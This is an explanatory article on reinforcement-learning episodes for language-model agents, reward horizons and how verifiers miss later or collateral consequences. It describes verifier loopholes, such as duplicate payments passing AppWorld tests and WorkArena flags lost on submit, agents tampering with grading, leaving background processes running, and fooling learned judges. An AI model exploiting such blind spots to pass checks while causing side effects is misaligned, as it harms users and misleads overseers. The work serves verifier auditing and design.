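# Episode boundaries and consequences that fall outside a language-model agent's reward horizon

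## How language-model agents are trained and graded in episodes

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act on a computer as well as write text. A coding agent runs commands and edits files, while a computer-use agent clicks and types in ordinary applications. Developers train both partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is the unit of this training. It consists of one run of an agent on one task, from a prepared starting state to the point where the run stops and is graded.

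The word "episode" is older than language models and comes from research on games and simulated robots. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface for such experiments. Its "reset" command begins an episode by putting the environment into an initial state. Resetting a simulated cart that balances a pole changes a few numbers, while resetting a coding agent's environment means discarding a whole computer, or something that behaves like one, and starting a clean copy.

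### One coding episode, step by step

Laboratories rarely publish details of how they train and grade agents, but *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon took an open model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages of training, one of which was for coding agents. That stage used about 4,000 tasks from three public collections, which included both terminal chores, such as managing logs and processing data, and bugs from real software projects. Each task is a folder with an instruction in plain language, a specification of the environment and a test script.

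Every run gets its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine. The machine starts in seconds because it is copied from a stored snapshot that already contains the project's code and the software it needs. The agent receives the instruction and a single tool, which runs any shell command and returns its output and a code for success or failure. The agent uses this tool to read files, edit them and build the program, and calls it tens to hundreds of times per episode.

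The run stops when the model writes a final answer with no further command in it, which signals that it considers the task done. The run also stops if it exhausts a budget or hits an error. The training system uploads the tests into the sandbox only after the run has stopped, then runs them against everything the agent left there. It returns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and then destroys the sandbox.

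The program that issues this verdict is the verifier. For repository tasks, where a repository is a project's code together with its history, the hidden tests often come from the project itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes how a pipeline turns pull requests (proposed changes to a project) into tasks. The pipeline takes a pull request that the project has already accepted and separates the fix from the tests. It then rolls the repository back to before the fix. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and the tests become the verifier. The tests must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code; if they don't, another agent reworks them.

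Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, write the same arrangement as a single expression, here without its task numbering:

$$y = V(q, F_A(q, S))$$

In this notation, *q* is the request, *S* the starting state, *F* the final state that agent *A* produces from them, *V* the verifier, and *y* the result, either 1 or 0. The verifier's only inputs are the request and the final state, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the result.

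### From a grade to a change in the model

The 1 or 0 is an outcome reward, a single reward given at the end of an episode for the whole episode, even if the agent ran two hundred commands. In the coding stage, Chang and colleagues use only this reward, with no credit for intermediate steps and no score from another model.

A lone result says little about whether the agent did well, because tasks differ so much in difficulty. Group-relative training gets around this by running the same task several times and comparing the runs with one another. The best-known version, and the one that Chang and colleagues use, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). With *G* runs of one task and rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the standard form gives run *i* the advantage

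$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the model's output in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If four of sixteen runs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so each passing run gets an advantage of about +1.68 and each failing run about −0.56. A passing run's advantage is larger when fewer runs pass. If only one run in sixteen passes, its advantage is 3.75, nearly four times what a passing run gets when half the group passes. If all sixteen pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Chang and colleagues drop such groups and sample others in their place. They also remove runs that failed for reasons unrelated to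 the agent, such as a sandbox that didn't start, since these would distort the average.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. The same team left it out when training a search agent whose noisy reward came from another language model. Dividing removes the size of the difference between rewards, so a lone run that beats the rest gets the same 3.75 whether it wins by a tenth of a point or a full point. In a paired comparison, the version without the division scored higher on held-out questions at every matched checkpoint.

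The formula assigns one advantage to the whole run, so a decisive edit and a careless deletion in the same passing run receive the same number, and the algorithm has no separate information about either. Averaged over many runs, a habit with no bearing on the tests should not be consistently reinforced or discouraged. Comparing runs also assumes that they all start from the same state. If the second run inherited the first run's half-finished edits, a difference in reward could reflect those edits instead of the agent's behaviour. The method therefore depends on resetting the environment before each run.

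### How an episode stops

Reinforcement learning distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Towers and colleagues define termination as an ending that depends on the state the environment has reached, typically success or failure at the task. Truncation depends on time, with the experimenters cutting off an episode that could have continued. Their example is a car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the end of the last lap is a termination, a car that would crash just past the finish line loses no reward, because the episode ends before the crash. If it is a truncation, the car should drive as though the race went on. Algorithms that estimate future reward therefore add that estimate after a truncation but not after a termination.

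Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* counts a time limit as termination if it is inherent in the environment and as truncation if it is imposed from outside. If the limit is inherent, the agent should be able to observe how much time remains.

A language-model agent's episode usually terminates when the agent declares the task done. It is truncated if it reaches a limit on turns, text or clock time. The search agent of Chang and colleagues could make at most 100 tool calls in training and had a budget of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for the whole run. Models also have a context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in at once, but filling it need not end the episode. Harbor is a framework for running agents on tasks in isolated environments, and its reference agent, Terminus-2, can summarise its earlier work when space runs short and then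 continue.

Time limits have grown a great deal. *Tasks*, the original guide to writing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, gives a default limit of 180 seconds for the agent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows a flat eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. On such tasks, the agent usually decides when the episode ends.

Training methods differ in how they treat a run that a limit has cut off. Chang and colleagues left truncated answers out of the update in two early stages, one for reasoning and one for coding problems without an agent's tools. In their later search stage, a run that used up its budget without giving an answer got a reward of −0.1. In Li and colleagues' formulation, the verifier grades the final state whether or not a limit cut the run off.

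### Grading a patch, grading a machine

Public benchmarks document more fully than training runs how much of the end state their tests can check. They are a fair guide to training because the two share tools. Harbor is meant for both evaluation and training, and Chang and colleagues store their coding tasks in its format.

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that misreads dates. It finds and corrects the faulty line. It also upgrades a library on the machine, starts a test server that it never stops, and deletes a folder of old logs outside the repository to free space.

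None of those side effects would reach the grader on SWE-bench. According to SWE-bench's *Overview*, the benchmark has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, and the main test of success is whether a set of previously failing tests now passes. A submission contains the task's identifier, the model's name and a patch (a text listing the lines to add and remove), according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*. The evaluation software applies the patch to the repository and runs the project's tests in a container (a lightweight isolated environment), not on the machine where the agent worked. If the corrected line works only with the upgraded library, and the patch does not record the upgrade, the tests may fail.

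*The Verification Horizon* describes the same practice in training. Test-based rewards for repository tasks evaluate only the final state of the repository, typically by applying the patch and running the tests. The Qwen Team's concern is that this also ignores how the agent arrived at its patch. An agent that finds the original fix online and copies it can get the same reward as one that worked it out. Patch-only grading is common for repository tasks but not necessary. The training tasks of Chang and colleagues include bugs from repositories, and for these bugs the tests run in the sandbox where the agent worked.

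Terminal-Bench began with that second approach. In the original design, the benchmark's software copies the tests into the agent's container after the agent has finished and runs them, by default in the same shell session, to check the final state of the terminal. Li and colleagues accordingly define the state of a Terminal-Bench task as the entire machine, including its files, installed software, configuration and running processes. When they saved the end states of failed attempts so that other agents could continue from them, some of those states contained emulated computers that were still running.

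Here the tests could detect the forgotten server, the upgraded library and the missing logs, but only if the task's author thought to check for them. The sample test in Terminal-Bench's guide runs one script and compares its output with one expected phrase. An agent can pass a test like that while leaving the rest of the machine in almost any state.

Terminal-Bench itself has since moved away from whole-machine grading. On 15 May 2026, Harbor (2026), which comes from the same team, introduced verification in a separate sandbox. The task's author lists the files to copy into that sandbox, and the verifier works from those copies. Starting with version 3.0, Terminal-Bench uses separate containers for the agent and the verifier, and Harbor's newer documentation labels the separate verifier as the default. This separation gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the grading, because it has no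 access to the verifier's machine, and lets the benchmark's maintainers regrade old runs after correcting a test.

In this mode, according to Harbor, verification covers only the copied files and not the full state of the container, such as running processes. The system also shuts down the agent's main service before it collects evidence from any supporting services, so that the agent's processes cannot interfere. The copied files can still be substantial. Terminal-Bench 3.0 accepts database snapshots and images of whole virtual machines, but someone must list them in advance. The tests could once have found the forgotten server in the example, but now it is gone before the verifier starts.

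### Grading work done in applications

The verifier for a computer-use task checks what the applications have saved, since there is usually no patch to extract. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop, established this approach. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each OSWorld task has a virtual machine snapshot to start from and a script that inspects the machine's final state and returns a number.

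*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, extends this to 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered across an inbox and a bank account. The benchmark runs its own copies of email, banking and chat services, because live websites change and block automated visitors. When the agent stops, or reaches its limit of 150, 300 or 500 steps, the verifier compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Most checkpoints test files and records directly. A language model judges things like the look of an edited image, and its judgements make up about 12% of the total score.

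Training can work the same way. In Chang and colleagues' training stage for general tool use, each task has its own database, which the agent's tools read and write. One task asks for a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. When the episode ends, the verifier checks the database and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The saved record stands in for everything that would normally follow from it. Nobody listens to the playlist, just as no finance department processes the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0.

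*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in older Windows software, records the relevant state before the agent starts and again after it finishes, stops early or reaches the 900-second limit. It then applies its checks. Comparing the two snapshots can reveal unwanted changes as well as missing ones, but only in the parts of the system that the benchmark's designers chose to record. The benchmark keeps all the agent's changes in a temporary storage layer on top of a fixed base image. It discards that layer after the checks, and the next run starts from the same image.

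## What the reward horizon excludes and what the grader merely overlooks

In all of these arrangements, the verifier returns a result and the machine is then discarded. The reward horizon is the last moment at which an event can affect that result, and a later consequence is an effect of the agent's actions that occurs after the horizon. If an agent deletes a backup during a task and the disk it protected fails a month later, the deletion happens before the horizon, but the resulting data loss is a later consequence.

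"Horizon" has other meanings in this field. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), which clarifies the vocabulary of long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or interactions between the starting state and completion. An agent's "time horizon" measures its ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a fixed success rate. An agent can do well on tasks that are very long by both measures even if its reward horizon falls seconds after its last command.

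The cut-off is also abrupt. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, γ, which reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), γ is typically 1 when developers train language agents on verifiable rewards, so the weight stays constant until the horizon, where it drops to zero. A mistake in the second command counts as much as one in the two-hundredth if either makes a test fail.

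### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that this cut-off limits what training can teach runs as follows.

1. The reward for an episode depends only on the record of that episode up to the horizon.
2. A later consequence is not in that record.
3. Two runs with the same record therefore get the same reward, whatever follows each of them.
4. Training therefore cannot prefer one of them to the other on the ground of what followed.

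Write *H* for the record, *g(H)* for the part of it that the verifier reads, and *Z* for whatever happens afterwards. The reward is then

$$R = V(g(H))$$

and *Z* does not appear in it.

Premise 1 describes a design choice. A developer could leave the sandbox running for a week before grading it, which would move the horizon a week later but not remove it. The horizon also extends past the agent's last command. If the tests run on the machine where the agent worked, a background job that deletes a file during the tests can change the verdict.

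The record can also include more than the end state. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, kept the outcome reward and added fixed rules that check each command as the agent issues it and penalize destructive ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench with and without the penalty, using five random seeds. The agent committed 3.71 violations per episode with the outcome reward alone and 0.66 with the penalty. Both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the results are a poor guide to how capable agents would behave. They do show that a reward can account for harm that doesn't change the test results, provided the harm is visible in the commands.

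Premise 2 is true by definition, but it only means that the consequence is missing from the record. The cause is usually there. If an agent deletes a backup, for example, a full listing of the disk would show that it is gone. The records of a careful run and a careless run therefore usually differ, so step 3 does not cover them. They get equal rewards only because *g* ignores the difference. Step 3 applies only to runs whose entire records match and whose futures differ because of luck or other people's actions.

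Step 4 also assumes that a run's merits affect the model only through its reward. This holds for group-relative training, where the advantage is computed from rewards alone. The phrase "on the ground of what followed" is important because *H* influences both *R* and *Z*, so the two can be correlated across runs. An agent that lists a folder's contents before emptying it may also make fewer of the mistakes that fail tests, in which case training favours care without measuring its later benefits. Care may also use more of something the reward measures, such as time. The argument shows only that *Z* makes no difference to the reward once *H* is fixed. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether models trained this way become careless.

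### A duplicate payment, a scheduled job and a deleted backup

AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps through code. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The benchmark's own solution sends three requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last one, which created a fourth request and an extra notification, and the run still passed AppWorld's tests. The tests check which database tables changed and whether earlier requests are intact, then match each new request to an expected share by its receiver. The duplicate has the same receiver as the original, so the tests merge the two into one entry, and no test counts the requests.

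The saved state contained everything needed to catch this error when grading began. Abrich added a check to a copy of the tests, requiring exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money. The new check rejected the duplicate in all three variants of the task and passed the correct runs. Without it, three published training methods would give a run with the duplicate request the same maximum reward as the correct run. Abrich worked this out from the methods' reward formulas and trained no model. Such a reward would neither discourage nor encourage duplicate requests.

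The tests did not enforce the frame condition, which is the requirement that everything the agent was not asked to change stays the same. In the notation above, the fault is in *g*, not in the horizon.

A scheduled job can appear in an episode's record even though its effects come after the episode ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can schedule tasks to run later. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Esc or Ctrl+C does not stop a task that the user scheduled by asking Claude directly. The task runs until the user asks Claude to cancel it or seven days pass. An agent in training might, for example, set up a nightly job to empty a folder that it has mistaken for a cache. When the episode ends, the job is on the schedule but the folder is still full. Ordinary background processes raise the same problem, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that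 Claude and Gemini agents leave some behind. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a physical example, in which an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building and the vase breaks only when it reaches the ground.

A verifier could read the schedule, but it would have to work out what the scheduled job will do, because an entry does no harm in itself and a nightly job may be exactly what the task asked for. It could also advance the machine's clock by a day and look again, which would bring the effect inside the horizon. This is feasible on an isolated machine, where what the job does tomorrow depends mostly on files that are already there. The length of the episode also matters, since a job that runs every five minutes will run 96 times in an eight-hour episode.

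Even with a complete snapshot and a fast clock, the verifier could only estimate how likely deleting the backup was to cause harm. It could not determine whether harm occurred. The snapshot would show that the backup is missing, but the deletion does harm only if the original data fails and a colleague then needs the copy. Otherwise, it just frees some space. The same end state can lead to either outcome, so this is the case to which step 3 strictly applies.

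Only the job's effect and the colleague's loss lie beyond the reward horizon. The duplicate payment lies within it, so a better test is enough to catch that error. A test for the job's effect needs a forecast or a longer run, and a test for the backup needs a judgement about what people will do.

Resetting the sandbox makes the problem worse. Once the training system has destroyed it, the job never runs and no colleague looks for the backup. The developer therefore can't find out what happened later, as a clinic might by tracing former patients. To produce these consequences, the developer would have to save the end state and run it forward, much as *SWE-Residual* did when it let other agents continue from failed attempts. Someone would also have to play the role of the colleague.

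Agents in use often work on machines that nobody resets, so the later consequences of their actions happen whether or not anyone grades them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept agents running around the clock for two weeks, each on a virtual machine with its own permanent storage. By default, the software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needed attention. Agents could also schedule tasks for set times, although both mechanisms often failed.

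A reward horizon can exist even without a reset. Li and Shi consider agents that make real phone calls to banks and customers. Nobody can reset a bank, but a reward computed when the call ends still excludes whatever the call causes the following week.

### Four runs of one task

Suppose an agent has to get a program working on a machine whose disk is full, and the training system has it attempt the task four times. Two runs pass the tests and two fail, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In one of the passing runs, the agent checked what each large folder was for before clearing anything. In the other, it deleted the only backup of a colleague's database. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives each passing run an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failing run −1. The update reinforces both passing runs equally, including the command that deleted the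 backup.

Now suppose the developer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each step to encourage efficiency. The careless run took 20 steps, and the careful run took 25 because it used five for checking. Suppose also that the failed runs took 25 steps each.

| Run | Steps | Advantage without step cost | Reward with step cost | Advantage with step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, careful | 25 | +1.00 | 0.75 | +0.95 |
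| Passed, careless | 20 | +1.00 | 0.80 | +1.05 |
| Failed | 25 | −1.00 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| Failed | 25 | −1.00 | −0.25 | −1.00 |

The careless run now scores higher, 0.80 against 0.75. The gap in advantage is modest here because most of the variation in reward within the group still comes from the difference between passing and failing, but it grows once the agent becomes good at the task. If all four runs in a group pass, two of them careful and two careless, the outcome reward alone provides no learning signal. With the step cost, the rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80, with an average of 0.775 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The careless runs then get an advantage of +1 and the careful runs get −1, the same as a failed run in the first group.

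Li and Shi explain that, in general, a group contributes to learning only to the extent that its rewards differ, so when every run succeeds, the differences come entirely from whatever else the reward measures. They use this to argue for penalizing bad actions, but it applies equally to a penalty for time. If the advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, those in the all-passing group would shrink to plus and minus 0.025, and training would push in the same direction but less strongly.

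The step penalty favours the shorter run, whether or not that run is destructive. If deleting the backup took ten extra commands, the careless run would need 30 steps and the careful run 25, so the same penalty would favour the careful run. The example shows that when a reward has no term for later harm, nothing in it offsets another term that happens to penalise care.

### Predicted consequences can enter the reward

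It is tempting to conclude that later consequences cannot enter the reward at all. That is true of realised consequences, since the training system computes the reward before they occur. It is false of predicted ones. A terminal value is a term in the final reward that estimates how good or bad the future will be from the end state:

$$R = V(g(H)) + \beta\,\hat{v}(S_T)$$

Here *S*_T is the end state, *v̂* is the estimate, and *β* sets its weight against the task itself.

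In the four-run example, the careless run leads by 0.05. Let *p* be the probability that the colleague will need the backup and *L* the resulting loss, on a scale where completing the task is worth 1. A terminal value of −*pL* reverses the ranking whenever *pL* is greater than 0.05. If *p* is 2%, *L* has to be greater than 2.5, and if *p* is one in a thousand, *L* has to be greater than 50. Losing a database could easily be that bad, but someone has to supply values for both *p* and *L*.

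*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies the idea to a robot that moves blocks and gets its tasks one at a time. The first task is to move block A to a red region, and the second is to move block B to a blue one. A planner that considers only the current task puts another block, F, in the blue region while completing the first task, and then has to move F again before it can finish the second. A planner that also counts the expected effort of future tasks moves F to a white region straight away, which takes slightly more effort at the start. The researchers could estimate the effort of future tasks because they had defined the set of possible next tasks. Krakovna and colleagues build a comparable term into a reward by simulating possible future tasks, a method that a later section examines.

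The original argument still holds with a terminal value. Two runs with identical end states get the same reward, even if one colleague's disk later fails and the other's does not. That is often desirable, because the difference is luck and the agent's decision was equally good or bad in both cases.

The weakness is that the estimate may be wrong. If the estimator puts the risk at 1% and the true figure is 10%, nothing will later expose the error, because the sandbox has been discarded. Training also pushes the agent towards end states that the estimator overrates. Li and Shi raise this problem for learned models that judge an agent's progress, saying that the agent eventually fools such models.

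### Whether the form of the reward is to blame

Another possible diagnosis is that ordinary rewards are too simple to express what people want. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action taken and perhaps the next state, not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They defined a policy as a rule that assigns one action to each state. For each way of specifying a task, they proved that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures.

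"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. A second example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too.

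These results depend on what the state includes. If the state in the grid also records the previous direction, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction is enough. Abel and colleagues also exclude rewards that depend on history, partly because such rewards are hard to learn when the history is long.

The reward horizon is a different kind of limit because it excludes events that happen after the episode ends. A grade for a whole episode can already depend on as much of the history as the verifier reads. It is also easy to define a Markov reward of −1 for the moment when a colleague looks for the backup and finds it gone, but training never reaches that moment. A richer class of reward functions would not help, because none of them can take as input an event that has yet to happen.

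*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) comes closer to the problem. It defines modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Its example is an instruction that the agent should always be able to return to the start state, whether or not it ever does. "Leave the machine so that a colleague could restore yesterday's data" is the same kind of instruction. Skalse and Abate proved that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal task does, but that no single reward does so in every environment, except in trivial cases. Abel and colleagues similarly proved that a task can be expressible by a reward in each of several environments but not by one reward that covers them all.

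This matters for training on thousands of different machines. Deleting a folder is harmless if a second copy exists but disastrous otherwise, so a fixed list of forbidden deletions will be wrong on some machines. Skalse and Abate object that writing a separate reward for each environment is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of it. This objection is weaker for sandboxes, because developers build them themselves. A verifier can copy the end state, run the restore command in the copy and check whether the data comes back. This directly tests, within the reward horizon, whether the data can be recovered, but not whether anyone will need it.

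The limit therefore comes mainly from measurement and from what the state includes. The form of the reward is an obstacle when a developer wants one fixed rule for every machine.

### Why bootstrapping at a time limit does not solve it

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to handle episodes that stop too early. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) first ask whether a time limit is part of the task or only part of the training.

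When the time limit is part of the task, a good learner exploits it. In their smallest example, the agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 on every later step. If the episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, so that the episode ends before any penalty.

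Pardo and colleagues saw similar behavior in a simulated one-legged robot. Its episodes lasted 300 steps, and it received the remaining time as an input. It learned to leap forward just before the limit to gain distance, which they call a "photo finish", and it would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. A coding agent has more control over the cut-off because it usually decides when its own episode ends.

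Where the limit exists only for convenience in training, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means filling in the missing future with the algorithm's own estimate of it. The value that the algorithm learns towards at each step is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

where *r* is the latest reward, *s′* is the state just reached and *v̂* is the estimated reward still to come. At a time limit, *v̂* acts as a terminal value that the algorithm has learned from experience.

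The test used a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move cost 1, staying put cost nothing, and episodes lasted at most three steps. Three versions of the agent learned different policies. The standard version always headed for the nearest goal, even without enough time to reach it. A version that knew the remaining time headed for the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put. The version with bootstrapping always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the right policy if there is no real time limit.

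The effect was large in the robot simulations too. With bootstrapping, the one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) later confirmed the benefit in *Learning to Locomote*, using a different learning algorithm and physics simulator. The improvement was clearest for the two simulated bodies that reached the time limit most easily.

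The grid agent never acted for more than three steps at a time, yet it learned the value of a goal further away than that because each episode started in a random cell. Some episodes began beside the larger goal, and from these the agent learned that the neighbouring cell was worth 49, which is 50 for reaching the goal minus 1 for the move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next cell out was then worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5, and the agent learned the values of more distant cells in the same way. Through this bootstrapping, the agent used rewards from other episodes to estimate those it would have received after the time limit.

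A coding agent has no such episodes to draw on. Each of its episodes starts from a prepared state, and none starts the morning after an earlier run, when a colleague is looking for a backup. If no reward ever arrives after an episode ends, the estimator has no data from which to learn how much harm a missing backup does. Pardo and colleagues stress that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting states so that the agent can explore widely enough to make them.

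Two features of current training add to the difficulty. Group-relative methods compare runs with one another, so they have no estimator of future reward. Most coding episodes also end in termination, and Towers and colleagues explain that algorithms then set the value of the future to zero. This amounts to predicting that the future is equally good from every end state, with or without the backup. To replace zero with a learned estimate, a developer would have to start some episodes from the states that earlier episodes left behind and reward what happens next.

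## Duplicate records, extra edits and processes left running

Many of the things an agent leaves behind are already in the end state when it stops, such as a duplicate payment request, a form field that nobody asked it to fill in, or a script still running in the background. Assessing these doesn't require a forecast, unlike estimating the harm from losing a backup.

### Where the frame condition comes from

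The frame condition's counterpart, the postcondition, requires a run to make the changes the user asked for. Abrich takes both terms from the theory of program specification and traces them to the "frame problem" of McCarthy and Hayes, who wrote in 1969 about how a program could reason about actions in formal logic. A rule that painting a block makes it red doesn't imply that the block stays where it was, so another rule has to state that painting doesn't move it. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts about the world, a complete description needs close to 100,000 rules about what stays the same. In 1995, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter took up the same problem for software procedures. If a specification requires only that a procedure move £50 between two accounts, a procedure that also closes a third account satisfies it.

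A verifier has an easier job than a logician, because it can compare the machine before and after instead of predicting what an action will leave alone. Let *D* be all the differences between the starting state and the end state, *R* the requested changes, and *P* the harmless by-products, such as new timestamps and log entries. A run is correct if

$$R \subseteq D \quad \text{and} \quad D \subseteq R \cup P$$

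The first condition is the postcondition and the second is the frame condition. The hard part is writing down *P*, which varies from task to task.

The comparison also has to count repetitions. A duplicate payment request differs from the original only in its identifier and creation time. If the verifier ignores those fields and treats *D* as an ordinary set, the two requests merge into one, much as they did in AppWorld's tests. Abrich therefore defines a full comparison using multisets, in which an item that occurs twice counts twice.

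### An audit that spoils correct runs

The AppWorld duplicate came from a larger audit. Abrich borrowed the method from mutation testing, in which developers deliberately add faults to a program to see whether its tests fail. The audit treated the benchmark's own solution as the program and the verifier as its tests. Abrich made one edit by hand to a correct run and executed the result through the benchmark's normal actions. A separate check inspected the saved state before the verifier graded it. A pass counted as a false positive only if this check confirmed the wrong effect.

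Abrich repeated the last write of the correct run in 48 AppWorld tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33 of those, the repeat added no write that the separate check could count, so it might have been harmless. The other six were confirmed false positives. Three were variants of the payment task, and three were variants of a task that adds songs to a music player's queue, where the edited run queued the same song twice.

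WorkArena failed for a different reason. Its agents work in a browser on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and equipment, and its designers had accounted for the frame condition. A script in the page sets a flag if any field outside the task changes, and the verifier gives a reward of 0 if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag is lost. When the verifier graded only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which an extra field had been changed. Abrich had planned 84 such comparisons, but 48 were invalid because serial numbers conflicted or the extra field was hidden or locked. The valid ones cover 12 fields on two of the four forms.

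WorkArena's software can also validate after every step, so Abrich tested that too, with one run per field and order:

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 12 | First | Caught in all 12 runs |
| Drop-down menu | Last | Caught in all 4 runs |
| Text box or link to another record | Last | Full reward in all 8 runs |

The likely cause is timing. A browser registers a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but a change to a text box only when the cursor leaves it. If the text box is the last field edited, the cursor leaves on the click that submits the form, and the new page wipes the flag before WorkArena checks it. A modified verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

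Planted omissions and wrong values produced no confirmed false positives in either benchmark. The verifiers rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the other nine were harmless because the form's default already held the requested value. The contrast suggests that these benchmarks are much better at checking that the requested change was made than at checking that nothing else changed, but it is partly due to Abrich making the edits after reading the verifiers' code. A study by Sun, which Abrich cites, provides some independent support. Sun altered valid end states from three benchmarks, and the benchmarks' evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all collateral changes.

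Adding one line of test code for each kind of task repairs AppWorld. For the song queue, the new test checks that the queue grew by exactly the requested number of songs. This test and the count of payment requests together rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends this kind of check.

Abrich also applied the repaired tests to 13 older runs by Claude and GPT models that had passed the original tests, and all 13 passed again. In one of those runs, the agent had queued music as asked but also started playing it, and neither version of the tests caught this. Comparing the whole end state with the expected one would catch it, but the test author would have to write out *P* for every task and allow for tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

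None of this shows how often agents make such changes, because every edit was written by hand. Repeating the last call was also the only unrequested change Abrich tried in AppWorld. In the benchmark's published runs from 2024, where agents acted on their own, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent an identical request twice, and in six of those the database ended up with both copies. None of the 89 runs that passed had repeated the call, so no agent got credit for a duplicate in these runs. But they came from different tasks than the ones with the gap, so they can't give a rate for those tasks.

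### When an agent can't tell whether a write went through

Agents sometimes send a request twice because they can't tell whether the first attempt worked. If an agent asks a payment service to charge a card and the connection times out, the charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The tasks are office routines such as invoicing customers or announcing a release. The sandbox injects a chosen fault into a chosen write, so every model faces the same one. Nine models, run in a minimal agent program and in three widely available ones, produced 25,930 episodes.

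The sandbox keeps a ledger of every effect the services carry out, and Li counts any excess execution as a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the customer is out the extra money until the refund, but a verifier that checked only the final balance would miss this because the balance is correct.

For the six strongest models, the rate of duplicates depended heavily on the fault:

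| What the agent saw | What happened to the write | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Executed once, reply lost | 0.5% |
| Server error | Executed once despite the error | 8% |
| Timeout | Still in transit, executed 90 seconds later | 56% |
| Success | Delivered twice | 74% |

These rates apply only to episodes in which a fault occurred, and Li doesn't estimate how common the faults are. No agent created a duplicate in an episode without a fault. In a training sandbox whose services always answer promptly, a model would therefore almost never make this mistake, so the verifier could almost never penalize it.

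When only the reply to a write is lost, strong models check whether the write arrived, find that it did, and continue. The same check fails when the request is still in transit, because the agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and then both requests arrive.

Li proves that more checking cannot solve this. A request may be lost or delayed for a long time, and until it arrives, the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must resend it at some point. It will therefore also resend a request that is merely delayed that long, and both copies will arrive. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In the experiment, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending, and every one created a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose listings update late, and they had allowed for that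 lag but not for the time the request might spend in transit.

The same mistake by an agent can also fall inside or outside the reward horizon depending on how long a request is delayed. Li's sandbox lets outstanding requests finish at the end of an episode before grading. A verifier that read the database as soon as the agent stopped would miss any duplicate that arrived afterwards. The agent can neither see nor control the delay, which could be as long as two hours in one of Li's experiments.

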